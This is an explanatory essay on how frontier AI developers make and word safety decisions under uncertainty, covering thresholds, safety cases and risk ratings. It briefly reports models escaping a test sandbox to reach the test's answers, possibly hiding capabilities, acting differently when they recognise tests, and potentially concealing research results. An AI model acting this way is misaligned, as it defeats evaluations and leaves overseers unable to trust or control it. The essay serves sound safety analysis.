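# How AI developers communicate and decide under safety uncertainty

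## What do AI developers have to decide, and what are they unsure of?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available. For each new model, they have to decide whether to continue training it, whether to let their own staff use it, and whether to offer it to the public. They make these decisions before anyone can show how dangerous the model is. Established standards offer limited help because most of those for AI risk predate models that can do many kinds of tasks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) says the field lacks a stable scientific consensus because the technology is changing so quickly.

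Without common standards, many developers have written their own safety frameworks, which are published policies on which capabilities are dangerous and what the company must do when a model has them. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared twelve such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine of them. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards or other action once a model reaches it. For example, OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology is the point where a model can give people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may not release a model at that level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A higher level, "Critical", also requires safeguards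 during development, whether or not the company plans a release.

### One model from training to release

A hypothetical frontier developer is training a new model, Heron. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which Heron attempts tasks such as writing software and a scoring system strengthens whatever behaviour led to success. Heron already runs programs and uses tools during training, so it can do damage before anyone outside the company has heard of it. Transformer reported in *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* that in July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test broke out of their isolated environment and into a database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and content, including the answers to the test.

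For training, the developer must therefore decide whether to start the run, whether to continue it as Heron's abilities grow, and how tightly to contain it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the company's approach since the July incident. The company holds that frontier training should have no live internet access, runs models inside several layers of isolation, and has teams of its strongest models look for a way out.

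Documentation for this step is newer than for the others. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI then called an aspiration. By November, it listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

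A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) takes the idea from industries such as nuclear power and aviation and divides a safety case into four parts: the scope within which the argument holds, the safety objectives, the arguments that the system meets them, and the evidence for those arguments. The system is presumed unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe. The developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and it then goes to the decision-makers. A safety framework covers all of a company's frontier models, whereas a safety case covers one system in one setting. The safety case also has to justify the framework by explaining why a model below the thresholds would be safe enough. Critics in the older industries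 have objected that safety cases can give a false sense of assurance, because a good one is hard to write and review.

Suppose Heron finishes training and the developer wants its engineers to use it in their daily work. Heron must first pass a decision gate, a point where work stops until named people judge that the model meets set conditions. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders makes recommendations on safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. According to the commentator thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's chief science officer, chief executive, board and a separate trust can each block large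 advances in capability.

When a developer uses a model internally, staff give it real tasks and permissions. In Transformer, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared the July incidents to a new aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and hits people who were never passengers. A model that writes its developer's research code could also damage that research, for instance by hiding inconvenient results.

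One document that covers this stage is the risk report, in which a developer periodically assesses the overall risk from its models, independent of any one release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, discusses unreleased models and the company's review before internal deployment. According to thezvi, Anthropic plans to issue one every three to six months, so a risk report may appear well after the decision it describes.

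The last decision is whether to release Heron, to whom, and with which safeguards. Testers first run a broad set of evaluations to see whether Heron may have reached a threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which explains how the company meets its legal duties, says such tests can help show that a model has not reached a threshold, which is called ruling out. A high score does not prove that the model has reached one, so the company also consults experts and outside evaluators and then makes what it calls a holistic judgment. When it cannot rule a threshold out, it has sometimes treated the model as having reached it, even without direct evidence, which is called precautionary classification.

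When developers release a model, they publish a system card, which is the public record of the release decision and describes the model's capabilities, tests, safeguards and risks. OpenAI also writes a Safety and Security Model Report to meet European and Californian rules. The company commits to documenting why it finds the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification.

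Developers can also decide to delay a release. OpenAI held back GPT‑6.1 Astra in 2026 because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

### Four things the developer does not know

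At each of these steps, the people deciding about Heron are unsure of the same four things, but how much each one matters varies by step.

They do not know everything that Heron can do. Test results depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full abilities through better instructions, more time, and additional software tools. A weak effort makes a model look less capable than it is, and users may find improvements after release that the testers never tried. OpenAI therefore treats the result of a one-time test as a lower bound on capability. A sketch of a safety case by Buhl and colleagues adds a margin for a year of expected progress in prompting and tools and for some further training. Once the model's abilities outgrow that margin, the developer must write a new case. A model might also conceal what it can do. Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation that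 the company's models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

How a model behaves outside the tests is a separate question from what it can do. Heron may be able to delete a company's files but never do so, or it may do so only in the fortieth hour of a task when every test lasted two hours. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and added monitoring before it restored limited access. A model may also recognise a test and act differently in it, and Anthropic also lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than it thinks.

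Developers also have to decide which safeguards to use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines "frontier mitigations" as protective measures on frontier models that reduce the risk of severe harm. They include training a model to behave as intended, restricting access, and detecting misuse. OpenAI uses several layers of protection so that if one fails, others can still prevent harm. How much this helps depends on whether the layers fail for separate reasons. If a filter and a monitor each miss one attack in ten, together they miss one in a hundred if their failures are unrelated, but one in ten if the same attacks get past both. A developer can measure each layer on known attacks and still be unsure which figure applies to attacks that haven't been invented yet.

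Even a developer that understood its model and safeguards perfectly would have to estimate how much harm a failure would cause. That depends on how many people want to carry out an attack, what else they would need, and how well their targets can defend themselves. OpenAI counts a risk as systemic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It estimates severity and probability for most of its risk categories, but says its method for harmful manipulation, such as influence campaigns, is at an early stage. It also points out that nobody can fully study the nuclear weapons threat outside a classified setting.

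The four gaps come in order, and a firm answer to an early one can make the later ones matter less. If Heron plainly cannot help anyone build a weapon, the quality of its weapons filter hardly matters. Buhl and colleagues observe that existing frameworks implicitly rely on this kind of argument, that a model is safe because it is unable to cause serious harm. As models grow more capable, that argument fails, and the developer has to argue instead from its safeguards or from the model's expected behaviour.

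### Chance, ignorance and confidence

Test results are uncertain partly because of chance. AI models usually produce their answers with some randomness, so Heron may fail a task on Monday and succeed on Tuesday even though nothing has changed. If testers give it the same hacking task 300 times and it fails every time, they can reasonably put its true success rate below 1 per cent, because at a rate of 1 per cent, 300 independent runs would all fail only about one time in twenty. With 3,000 failures in a row, they could say the same of 0.1 per cent. More runs reduce the effect of chance on the estimate, but not on each attempt. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, a million attempts by users would still produce about 1,000 successes, and nobody could say in advance which attempts would succeed.

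But all those runs used one set of instructions, one set of tools and one time limit. A patient attacker who splits the task into smaller steps might succeed one time in five, and three million repeats of the original test would not reveal it. Statisticians call chance variation aleatory uncertainty and lack of knowledge epistemic uncertainty. Repeating a test averages out the effects of chance on the score, but testers learn nothing about what the test does not cover. For that they need other evidence, such as stronger elicitation, new tasks, outside testers or observation of the model in use. A narrow margin of error for a test score therefore accounts only for chance, though readers may easily take it to cover all the uncertainty.

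Risk is also distinct from confidence in the estimate of that risk. In the safety standard that Ziosi and colleagues follow, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Confidence is how strongly the evidence supports a claim. For example, a mechanic who has had a used car on the lift and knows that model's repair history might put the chance of a breakdown this winter at one in twenty. A neighbour who has listened to the engine for a minute might give the same figure. They state the same risk, but a patch of rust under the bonnet should change the neighbour's estimate a lot and the mechanic's very little. People can also be confident that a risk is high, as when the mechanic is sure that the brakes will fail.

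The safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues separates risk from confidence. Its objective is to keep the yearly probability that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million. The developer separately explains how confident it is that each claim in the argument is true and that the system meets the objective, though how to calculate that confidence is a problem of its own. A board needs to know both the risk and the developer's confidence, because a low risk estimate may be a reason to go ahead if the evidence is strong, but a reason to wait for more tests if it is thin.

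### Three faults that a report can have

Heron's system card could go wrong in its treatment of uncertainty in several ways, and it is easy to run them together.

Settled-sounding reporting presents a conclusion as closed without showing how uncertain it is, whether or not the conclusion is true. Suppose the developer has overwhelming evidence that Heron cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, and the card states flatly that it cannot. The company is right to be sure and is hiding nothing, but readers still cannot tell this statement from one based on a single afternoon of tests.

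Overconfidence means stating more certainty than the evidence warrants. A statement can be overconfident even when it acknowledges doubt. For example, the card might put the probability that Heron is below the threshold at 95 per cent and list reasons for doubt, when the evidence would support only 70 per cent. Its writers would believe what they wrote, but they would have misjudged how much their tests could show.

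Strategic misrepresentation is knowingly slanting or omitting information to influence a decision. A developer can do this by claiming to be less certain than it is. For example, the developer would be deceiving its readers if it had strong evidence that Heron had crossed a threshold but wrote that the results were inconclusive to delay expensive safeguards.

These faults can occur together, and a reader who sees only the finished card often cannot tell which are present. The reader can spot a flat sentence on the page, but has to compare the sentence with the evidence to detect overconfidence, and has to learn what its writers knew to detect misrepresentation.

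If published conclusions turn out to be firmer than their evidence, there are three possible explanations. The first is limited resources. Developers may lack the time, money and methods to find out how uncertain their conclusions are, so they report more certainty than their tests can support. The second is strategic misrepresentation. Developers may know of serious doubts and play them down or leave them out, because regulators, customers or investors might otherwise decide differently. The third is institutional design. Frameworks, laws and release procedures may require a yes or a no, and testers' doubts may be lost before publication without anyone intending to hide them.

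## How do developers word uncertainty in their safety reports?

Developers state most of their conclusions about dangerous abilities in one of five ways. They may write that they have ruled out that a model has crossed a threshold, that they cannot rule this out, or that they are treating the model as if it had crossed the threshold. When they rate a risk instead, they may call it "very low but not negligible", or add that they are less confident in a conclusion than before. These phrases oblige developers to do different things, and none of them stands for a fixed probability.

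When a developer says it has "ruled out" that a model has crossed a threshold, it is claiming that the model lacks the ability in question, and it usually avoids the duties that crossing would trigger. "Ruled out" sounds certain, but no test can provide certainty. One developer might rule out the ability after Heron fails a hacking task 300 times, while another might want 3,000 failures and a second team of testers. Readers who see only the words "ruled out" cannot tell which standard the developer applied.

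Readers learn even less about the model from "cannot rule out". A developer could truthfully write it about a model with a 2 per cent chance of being over the threshold and about one with a 70 per cent chance. What the developer must do next depends on its policy. In 2025, Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards for any model that had reached a threshold, and also for any model that the company had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below one. Doubt was therefore enough to require the safeguards, which would not have been the case under a policy that required proof that a model had crossed the threshold.

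Precautionary classification commits the developer to act, which can be right even when the model is probably below the threshold. Suppose the safeguards cost C and would prevent the loss from releasing a dangerous model without them, which averages L. They are then worth having whenever the probability that the model is over the threshold exceeds C divided by L. If L is 100 times C, any probability above 1 per cent is enough. Readers can therefore infer that the developer took seriously the possibility that the model was over the threshold, but not that it thought this likely.

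### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic used the first three phrases about a single model when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy at the time sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. All its earlier models ran under ASL-2, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. ASL-2 also included protection against opportunistic theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. ASL-3 called for defences against sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic had decided that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3, but it expected that later models might, so it began putting the safeguards in place, as it explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

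Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes how the company reached its decision. Testers evaluated several snapshots of Opus 4 from different points in training, including versions that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. To be conservative, they included every snapshot's scores in the final capabilities report. Compared with Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 did better on tasks about acquiring viruses, used tools better, and behaved more worryingly when experts probed it for dangerous help. Several outside testers reported that it performed in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tested before. One internal team wrote up the results, a second team criticised the write-up, and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive made the decision.

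Anthropic had not determined that Claude Opus 4 passed the weapons threshold, but it could not "clearly rule out" ASL-3 risks. It had ruled out that the model needed the next level, ASL-4. It therefore released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards as a "precautionary, provisional action". Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, stayed at ASL-2 because its dangerous abilities had not improved enough.

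Anthropic's safeguards for Opus 4 included classifiers, separate models that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow class of weapons information. The company also put more than 100 security controls around the weights, including limits on how fast data could leave its secure systems, which would make a file as large as a frontier model slow to steal. It promised to keep testing the model and said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if the model turned out to be below the threshold. Its second reason for acting early was that it could practise running the safeguards before it needed them, so the decision to classify the model this way is only partly evidence about the model itself.

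Of the three conclusions, the one about ASL-4 mattered most if it was wrong, because Opus 4's safeguards would then have been too weak. If the model was instead below the ASL-3 threshold, Anthropic had spent money and blocked some harmless requests unnecessarily. Anthropic ran a separate round of expert testing for ASL-4, but in the card's conclusions it stated in brackets that it had ruled out that level, without saying how sure it was.

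### Anthropic's wording in 2026

The following February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research. But Anthropic (2026) added in a policy update that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later it rewrote the policy. The company must still address whether a model has crossed each threshold, but it now gives more weight to overall risk ratings and less to the terms "rule-in" and "rule-out". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's first under the new policy, explains the change.

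Anthropic's rating "very low but not negligible" developed from wording used in a practice exercise. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Their summary called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible", and the report itself (Anthropic, 2025) used "not completely negligible". Anthropic shortened this to "not negligible" in its February 2026 report on sabotage by Opus 4.6. In April it applied the shorter phrase to the risk that Mythos Preview would be used to produce known chemical and biological weapons.

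A developer that calls the risk "very low" is making a claim about the whole situation, including safeguards, and admitting that some risk remains, but it doesn't give a figure or a period of time. Many people would call both a one-in-a-thousand and a one-in-a-million risk "very low". For a catastrophe that would kill a million people, the first means 1,000 expected deaths and the second means one. The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched sets its limit at one in ten million a year, a figure that a reviewer can at least dispute.

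Anthropic worded its verdict on Mythos Preview differently for each of four dangers. Besides the rating for known weapons, it called the risk from novel weapons "low (with substantial uncertainty)". It called the risk from misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developer did not intend, "very low, but higher than for previous models". It concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold for automated research, but held this "with less confidence than for any prior model".

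That last phrase gives no starting point, so it could describe a fall in confidence from 99 to 95 per cent or from 80 to 55. The starting point was also in dispute, since METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had found February's "very low" rating inadequately supported. Anthropic did explain why it was less sure. Mythos Preview scored so highly on many of the most objective tests that they could no longer measure the limits of its abilities. The company therefore had to rely more on performance trends, which it called noisy and backward-looking, and on staff's impressions of the model, which it called subjective.

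Anthropic described what had gone wrong more specifically than it worded its ratings. It reported that it had discovered oversights late in its evaluations that put it at risk of underestimating the model's abilities, and that it was not confident it had found every such problem. In a separate update on alignment risk, it disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these errors posed significant risks with this model, but it judged the same rigour insufficient for more capable ones. These disclosures are more useful to decision-makers than the ratings because they identify what to fix before the next model.

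The question Anthropic left open about Opus 4 remained open for its successors. In the Mythos Preview card, the company wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes the threshold for known weapons, and it applied strong safeguards anyway. It added that with such safeguards in place, it may analyse in less detail whether a model has crossed the threshold, because the answer matters less to the overall risk. This saves effort, but the rating then depends on the safeguards working. In August, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had missed for eleven months, and it retroactively worsened its rating for known weapons, according to a blogger's reading of the new risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

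Even when a developer firmly states that a model has not crossed a threshold, that conclusion depends on how the developer interprets the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons was whether a model could "significantly help" capable attackers. Anthropic conceded that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already could, since they make skilled people more productive in general. It judged Mythos Preview by what it had meant the threshold to cover, a step change comparable to constant access to a world-leading expert, and found that the model fell short. In May, Anthropic revised the threshold to match the danger it had in mind more closely.

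Anthropic's reports from summer 2026 distinguish between "low" and "very low" alignment risk. In June, its card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 rated the risk "low" in the executive summary and "very low" in the body, and Anthropic (2026) later corrected the summary to "very low". The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published at the end of that month, rated the risk very low "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". In July, Anthropic also rated the risk for Claude Opus 5 very low, and added that the covert abilities it had observed did not reduce its confidence. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic's August risk report raised the rating to "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

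In its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic kept the new rating and attributed it to "increased uncertainty" after the incidents. Greater uncertainty can legitimately raise a risk estimate. Suppose a developer is 90 per cent sure that the yearly risk of catastrophe is one in a million, but sees a 10 per cent chance that it has misunderstood its model and the risk is one in a thousand. The average is about one in 10,000, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the developer has misunderstood its model. If incidents raise that chance to 20 per cent, the overall risk roughly doubles, although neither of the two estimates has changed. Readers of "low rather than very low" cannot tell whether Anthropic's best guess got worse or the company only trusts that guess less. In the second case, more testing might bring the rating back down.

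### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Other developers use different forms. In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi (2026) compared eight release documents from four companies and asked whether an outsider could follow the steps from test result to safety claim.

Google DeepMind came closest to an unqualified "ruled out". In the short model card for Gemini 3 Pro, it stated that the model had not reached any of its critical capability levels, its term for capability thresholds. It gave the definitions and its reasoning in a separate report. Samadi sees no harm in splitting the documents, as long as readers can easily get from one to the other. Readers who see only the card get a conclusion that sounds settled, without the reasoning behind it.

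According to Samadi, Meta reported that Muse Spark's abilities in chemistry and biology had likely reached a high-risk category before safeguards, and that the remaining risk with safeguards was acceptable for use in its Meta AI product. Reporting the model's abilities separately from the product's risk lets readers see how much depends on the safeguards. But "acceptable" is a judgment about how much risk to take. Readers can't infer a probability from it, because two companies with the same risk estimate could disagree about whether that risk is acceptable.

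OpenAI has worded uncertainty in several ways. In 2024 it gave GPT-4o an overall risk rating of "medium", taken from the worst of its categories. Samadi warns that readers may remember such a label and forget the tests behind it. In the card for its o1 model, OpenAI cautioned that its results were only a lower bound, so readers can infer that the model's capabilities are probably greater than measured, but not by how much. In July 2025, two months after Opus 4, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* treated the model as "High" in biology as a precaution, while stating that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In August 2026, OpenAI used the phrase "cannot rule out" about GPT-6 Astra and the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, and less than a month later it classified the model at that level.

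### Scales that tie words to numbers

Intelligence analysts ran into the same problem in 1951, when Sherman Kent's office at the CIA called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Kent, a senior analyst, recounted in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant a chance of about 65 per cent. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase with him, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

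American intelligence agencies now follow a common standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, which gives each term a range. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has a scale of its own. The main terms are:

| IPCC term | Probability | US intelligence term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
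| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

The two scales define the same words differently. The IPCC would call an event with a 15 per cent chance "unlikely", while an American intelligence analyst would call it "very unlikely", so a scale helps only readers who know which one the writer is using.

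Both bodies also separate probability from confidence. The IPCC rates its confidence in a finding on five levels, from very low to very high, based on how good the evidence is, how consistent it is, and how much experts agree. It normally adds a probability term only when the evidence is strong enough. The American directive forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. Anthropic's "low (with substantial uncertainty)" would be hard to fit into either system.

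None of the four AI developers above gives probability ranges for its summary ratings. Anthropic's August risk report comes closest to using a graded scale of likelihood. In the headings of its argument about misalignment, Anthropic describes possibilities as "somewhat unlikely", "unlikely" or "very unlikely", and the report includes a section of definitions. But the ratings that most readers see, in system cards, are "low" and "very low". These describe risk, so they combine probability with severity.

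The IPCC's scale is too coarse at the low end for developers to borrow unchanged. Its lowest term covers everything from zero to 1 per cent, so a one-in-200 chance of catastrophe and a one-in-ten-million chance would get the same label. Developers would need extra terms at the bottom of the scale, or plain numbers, and some way to justify them.

### How readers take stated uncertainty

*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether readers understand the IPCC's words for probability as intended. The researchers gave 223 people in the United States sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probability each one conveyed. Some participants saw only the words, some could also look up the official table, and some saw the range printed beside the word. People differed widely in how they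 read the same term, and their estimates were closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC meant. Their views on climate change also affected their readings. Participants who saw the range beside the word gave answers that were closer to the official meaning and agreed more with one another.

The researchers then repeated the comparison abroad with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages, and found the same pattern across the samples (Budescu, Por and colleagues, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, 2014). Readers tend to interpret the phrases as closer to 50% than intended, so they may take "very unlikely" to mean a bigger chance than its author had in mind. Vague wording about a rare danger can therefore alarm people as well as reassure them.

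A developer might worry that admitting doubt will make readers trust it less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), which reports five experiments with a total of 5,780 people, including one experiment on the BBC News website. Participants read a figure on a subject such as unemployment or migration, either alone or with a statement of uncertainty. The statement was either a numerical range or a verbal remark that the true figure could be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, mostly in response to the verbal version. Developers' reports also mostly use verbal statements, such as "substantial uncertainty" and "less confidence".

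These results do not transfer directly to an executive who reads a system card before a release. The participants were members of the public who read a sentence or two and had no decision to make. An executive has money and a schedule at stake, can ask the testers what they meant by "very low", and may have read their last five reports. The statistics also came from official bodies with little to gain from any particular figure, while a system card comes from the company that wants to sell the model. A reader might take the company's admission of doubt as honesty or as legal cover, and van der Bles and colleagues did not test which.

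The kind of uncertainty is also different. Statisticians base an unemployment figure on a sample of people and can calculate how wide its range should be. No such method gives a range for the chance that an AI model will help cause a catastrophe that has never happened. The experiments also measured trust and understanding, whereas a board needs to know whether the wording leads to better decisions. An executive could trust a report completely, read "very low" exactly as its author meant it, and still approve a model too early.

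Even experienced professionals can disagree about what vague words mean. Kent's colleagues estimated probabilities for a living and had drafted the sentence together, but they still disagreed by 60 percentage points about what it meant.

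## How confident can a safety case be?

To put a number on its confidence, a developer has to know every step between its tests and its conclusion. A safety case lays out those steps, so in principle the developer can rate its confidence in each one and combine the ratings. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried this on a small part of a safety case about hacking. To be 95 per cent sure of a conclusion that depended on seven components, they had to be about 99.3 per cent sure of each one.

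### From the top claim to the evidence

Barrett and colleagues started from a template by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute. It sets out an "inability" argument, in which the developer argues that its model cannot cause the harm. The top claim, that deploying the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk, is supported by two sub-claims. The first is that the system would not make attackers better at conventional cyberattacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. The second is that it poses no risk of novel cyberattacks.

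The developer keeps breaking claims down until evidence can support them directly. It can split a claim into parts, replace it with a similar claim that is easier to check, or attach evidence to it. One claim near the bottom of the template is that the model scored no higher than a cybersecurity apprentice on a set of tasks. The test record settles that claim, but other claims are forecasts that no record can settle.

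Barrett and colleagues illustrate this by expanding the sub-claim about novel attacks with invented details. In their example, the developer claims that it would need at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take the model offline. That depends on three further claims: monitoring detects every novel attack within a day, the developer promptly revises its safety case, and it switches the model off within a day of finding that the top claim no longer holds. Even if all three are true, the total could exceed seven days if staff pause between steps. Barrett and colleagues therefore add an explicit side-claim that there will be no delay, which a reviewer can then question, for example by asking who would be on duty over a public holiday.

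Another part of their example uses a replacement claim. The developer observes that no past novel attack caused more than $1 billion of damage in the week after its detection, and infers that no attack carried out with AI would either. The reviewer can ask why attacks by people without AI should be a guide. Barrett and colleagues do not present the example as a strong argument, and they note that it counts only financial harm.

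They assessed the case with Assurance 2.0, a method by the safety researchers Bloomfield and Rushby. The developer first builds the positive case, in which each step must follow logically and the evidence must be strong enough to treat the lowest-level claims as true. The developer then looks for doubts and tries to resolve them. Finally, it records any that remain and decides whether they are small enough to accept.

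Assurance 2.0 includes measures of how much a piece of evidence adds to confidence in a claim. A developer that goes from 90 to 95 per cent sure of a claim after a test has learnt less than one that goes from 50 to 95. A second test adds most when its result would be surprising if the claim were false. Suppose the developer is 80 per cent sure that Heron is below a hacking threshold. An outside team runs tests that Heron would fail 95 per cent of the time if it is below the threshold, but only 30 per cent if it is above. If Heron fails them, the developer can be about 93 per cent sure. If the developer instead repeated its own tests, Heron might fail them 99 per cent of the time if it is below the threshold and 97 per cent if it is above, because the tests would miss the same abilities as before. After that failure, the developer would still be only about 80 per cent sure.

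### A strong claim or a firm one

The difference between risk and confidence matters inside a safety case too, because a claim can include a probability. For example, a developer might claim that Heron has at most a 1 per cent chance of contributing to a billion-dollar cyberattack this year. Barrett and colleagues treat the developer's confidence in that claim as a second probability, which is the probability that the developer's argument adequately supports the claim.

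The developer can sometimes show that the risk is lower by making a weaker claim with more confidence. Suppose it is 60 per cent confident in an argument that Heron poses no cyber risk at all, and 95 per cent confident in an argument that the risk is at most 1 per cent. If an argument fails, the board has no limit on the risk and, in the worst case, must assume that harm is certain. The first argument therefore shows only that the risk is at most 40 per cent. The second shows that it is at most about 6 per cent, which is the 5 per cent chance that the argument fails plus the roughly 1 per cent risk that the claim allows. The true risk is probably much lower in both cases, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion, but the developer has not shown that.

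The smaller the risk a safety case claims, the more confidence its argument requires, because the chance that the argument is wrong can be greater than the stated risk. In some older industries, such as car electronics and aircraft software, standards specify how much safety work a given level of risk requires. Frontier AI has no equivalent standards, so each developer decides for itself how much is enough.

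### The seven-component calculation

Barrett and colleagues based their calculation on a fragment in which all seven components had to hold for the conclusion to follow. They combined the confidence levels in two ways. The product method multiplies them, so seven components at 99.3 per cent each give an overall confidence of about 95.2 per cent. The other method adds up the doubts, so seven doubts of 0.7 per cent total 4.9 per cent and leave 95.1 per cent. If the developer were only 95 per cent sure of each component, its overall confidence would be about 70 per cent by the first method and 65 per cent by the second.

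A full safety case would have many more components. The same formulas show how quickly the requirement rises:

| Components | Overall confidence if each is held at 99.3%: product method | Overall confidence if each is held at 99.3%: sum of doubts | Needed in each for 95% overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 95% | 95% | 99.3% |
| 20 | 87% | 86% | 99.7% |
| 50 | 70% | 65% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 50% | 30% | 99.95% |

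Developers can reach 99.3 per cent confidence in some components fairly easily. After Heron failed a hacking task 300 times in a row, its testers were about 95 per cent confident that its success rate was below 1 per cent, and about 200 more failures in a row would raise that to 99.3 per cent. But no number of test runs could make anyone 99.3 per cent sure that executives will switch off a profitable model within a day. Barrett and colleagues expect judgments about the future to be the hardest part of the problem.

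The product method assumes that the components are independent, so that finding one to be false would not change the developer's confidence in the rest. But a single mistake, such as weak elicitation, could undermine several at once. When every component has to be true, this overlap raises the overall confidence above the product. If the seven components were certain to be either all true or all false, the developer could be 99.3 per cent sure of all of them. A developer that does not know how its components are related can add up its doubts about each one and subtract the total from 100 per cent. Because this counts any shared doubt several times, the result is a minimum for the overall confidence, provided that the ratings of the individual components are right.

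Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers might do better by supporting one claim with several different arguments, each sufficient on its own. For example, two independent arguments that each have a 92 per cent chance of being sound would together give more than 99.3 per cent confidence in the claim. But correlation between the arguments lowers that confidence. If both use the same test results, and there is a 3 per cent chance that those results are misleading, their combined confidence cannot exceed 97 per cent. A third argument from the same results would not raise that limit. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether developers can find enough separate arguments to reach the confidence needed when the potential harms are catastrophic.

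Many safety specialists distrust such numbers altogether. Barrett and colleagues cite a review by Graydon and Holloway, who found that methods of calculating confidence could give implausible results and needed more validation before anyone relied on them for critical systems. In separate interviews with 19 practitioners, 13 viewed these methods negatively and only one positively. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves say that the overall figure means little on its own and recommend using it to compare arguments or to find the weakest parts of one. Even if its exact value is unreliable, the seven-component result is a useful check on developers' claims, because a developer that says it is highly confident in a long argument should be able to explain how it became almost certain of each step.

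### Finding and ranking the doubts

A defeater is a specific doubt that would undermine a claim if it were correct. Some defeaters are evidence that the claim is false. For instance, attackers have exploited software flaws for long periods before anyone noticed, which counts against the claim that monitoring will detect every novel attack within a day. Others concern the quality of the evidence, such as staff knowing the date of an emergency drill in advance. A third kind concerns whether the claim follows from the evidence, even if the evidence is sound. The drill may have gone perfectly, but because no revenue was at stake, it is weak evidence of what executives would do in a real emergency.

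Barrett and colleagues think the doubt about monitoring would probably survive scrutiny. If a developer cannot remove or reduce a doubt of that size, it has not established its top claim. They treated the remaining doubt as minor only so they could continue the example.

The people who write a safety case are badly placed to find its defeaters because they usually want to show that the system is safe and tend to notice evidence that agrees with them. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend explicitly assigning other people, including some from outside the company, to find flaws. The developer then prioritizes the doubts by how likely each one is to be correct, how much it would reduce overall confidence, whether it would break the logic of the argument, and how much work it would take to resolve. A probable flaw that would invalidate the whole case and takes a week to investigate should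 come before an unlikely one that would take six months.

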